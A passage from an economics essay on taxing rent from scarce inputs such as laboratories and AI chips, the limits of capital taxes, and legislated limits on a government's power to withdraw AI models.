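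Public laboratories could do more to reduce the rent that owners of a scarce input collect, because they add to its supply. They would help most with slow, specialised tests that have few suppliers, and very little with standard binding tests, where companies already expand quickly. Public hospitals could also run more late-stage trials. Among drug trials that started in 2023, 25.6 percent of industry-funded trials were in the later phases, compared with 16.1 percent of NIH-funded trials.

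A tax reduces the owner's income but not the owner's power to refuse customers. A well-designed tax on rent doesn't reduce supply. In the earlier example, the owner of a laboratory that costs 1 to run charges 2 because nobody can add another. If the government takes half of the rent, the owner keeps 1.5, which covers the running cost, and has good reason to stay open. If it takes 60 percent of all revenue, the owner keeps 0.8, which is too little to cover that cost, and closes.

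Governments can't easily tell rent from the return that pays for building the next laboratory or chip factory. Charles Jones asks whether to tax AI chips and spend the money on safety. While chips are scarce, such a tax would come largely out of existing rent, but a lasting tax could discourage new production and prolong the scarcity.

Trammell and Patel's progressive tax on capital would reach much more income, including ordinary returns. They admit it would slow growth and that owners could avoid it by investing elsewhere. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and sends all new investment to one would have twice as much there as in the other after around a decade if capital earns 5 percent a year, and after one year if it earns 100 percent. A country acting alone would therefore lose its tax base most quickly when growth was fastest. Taxes on land and minerals avoid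 this problem, but natural resources earn only about 5 percent of global income.

None of these remedies limits a government's veto, and public ownership of computing power could strengthen it. Limiting the veto would require legislation that sets out when officials may withdraw a model, what evidence they must publish and who can overrule them. Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.
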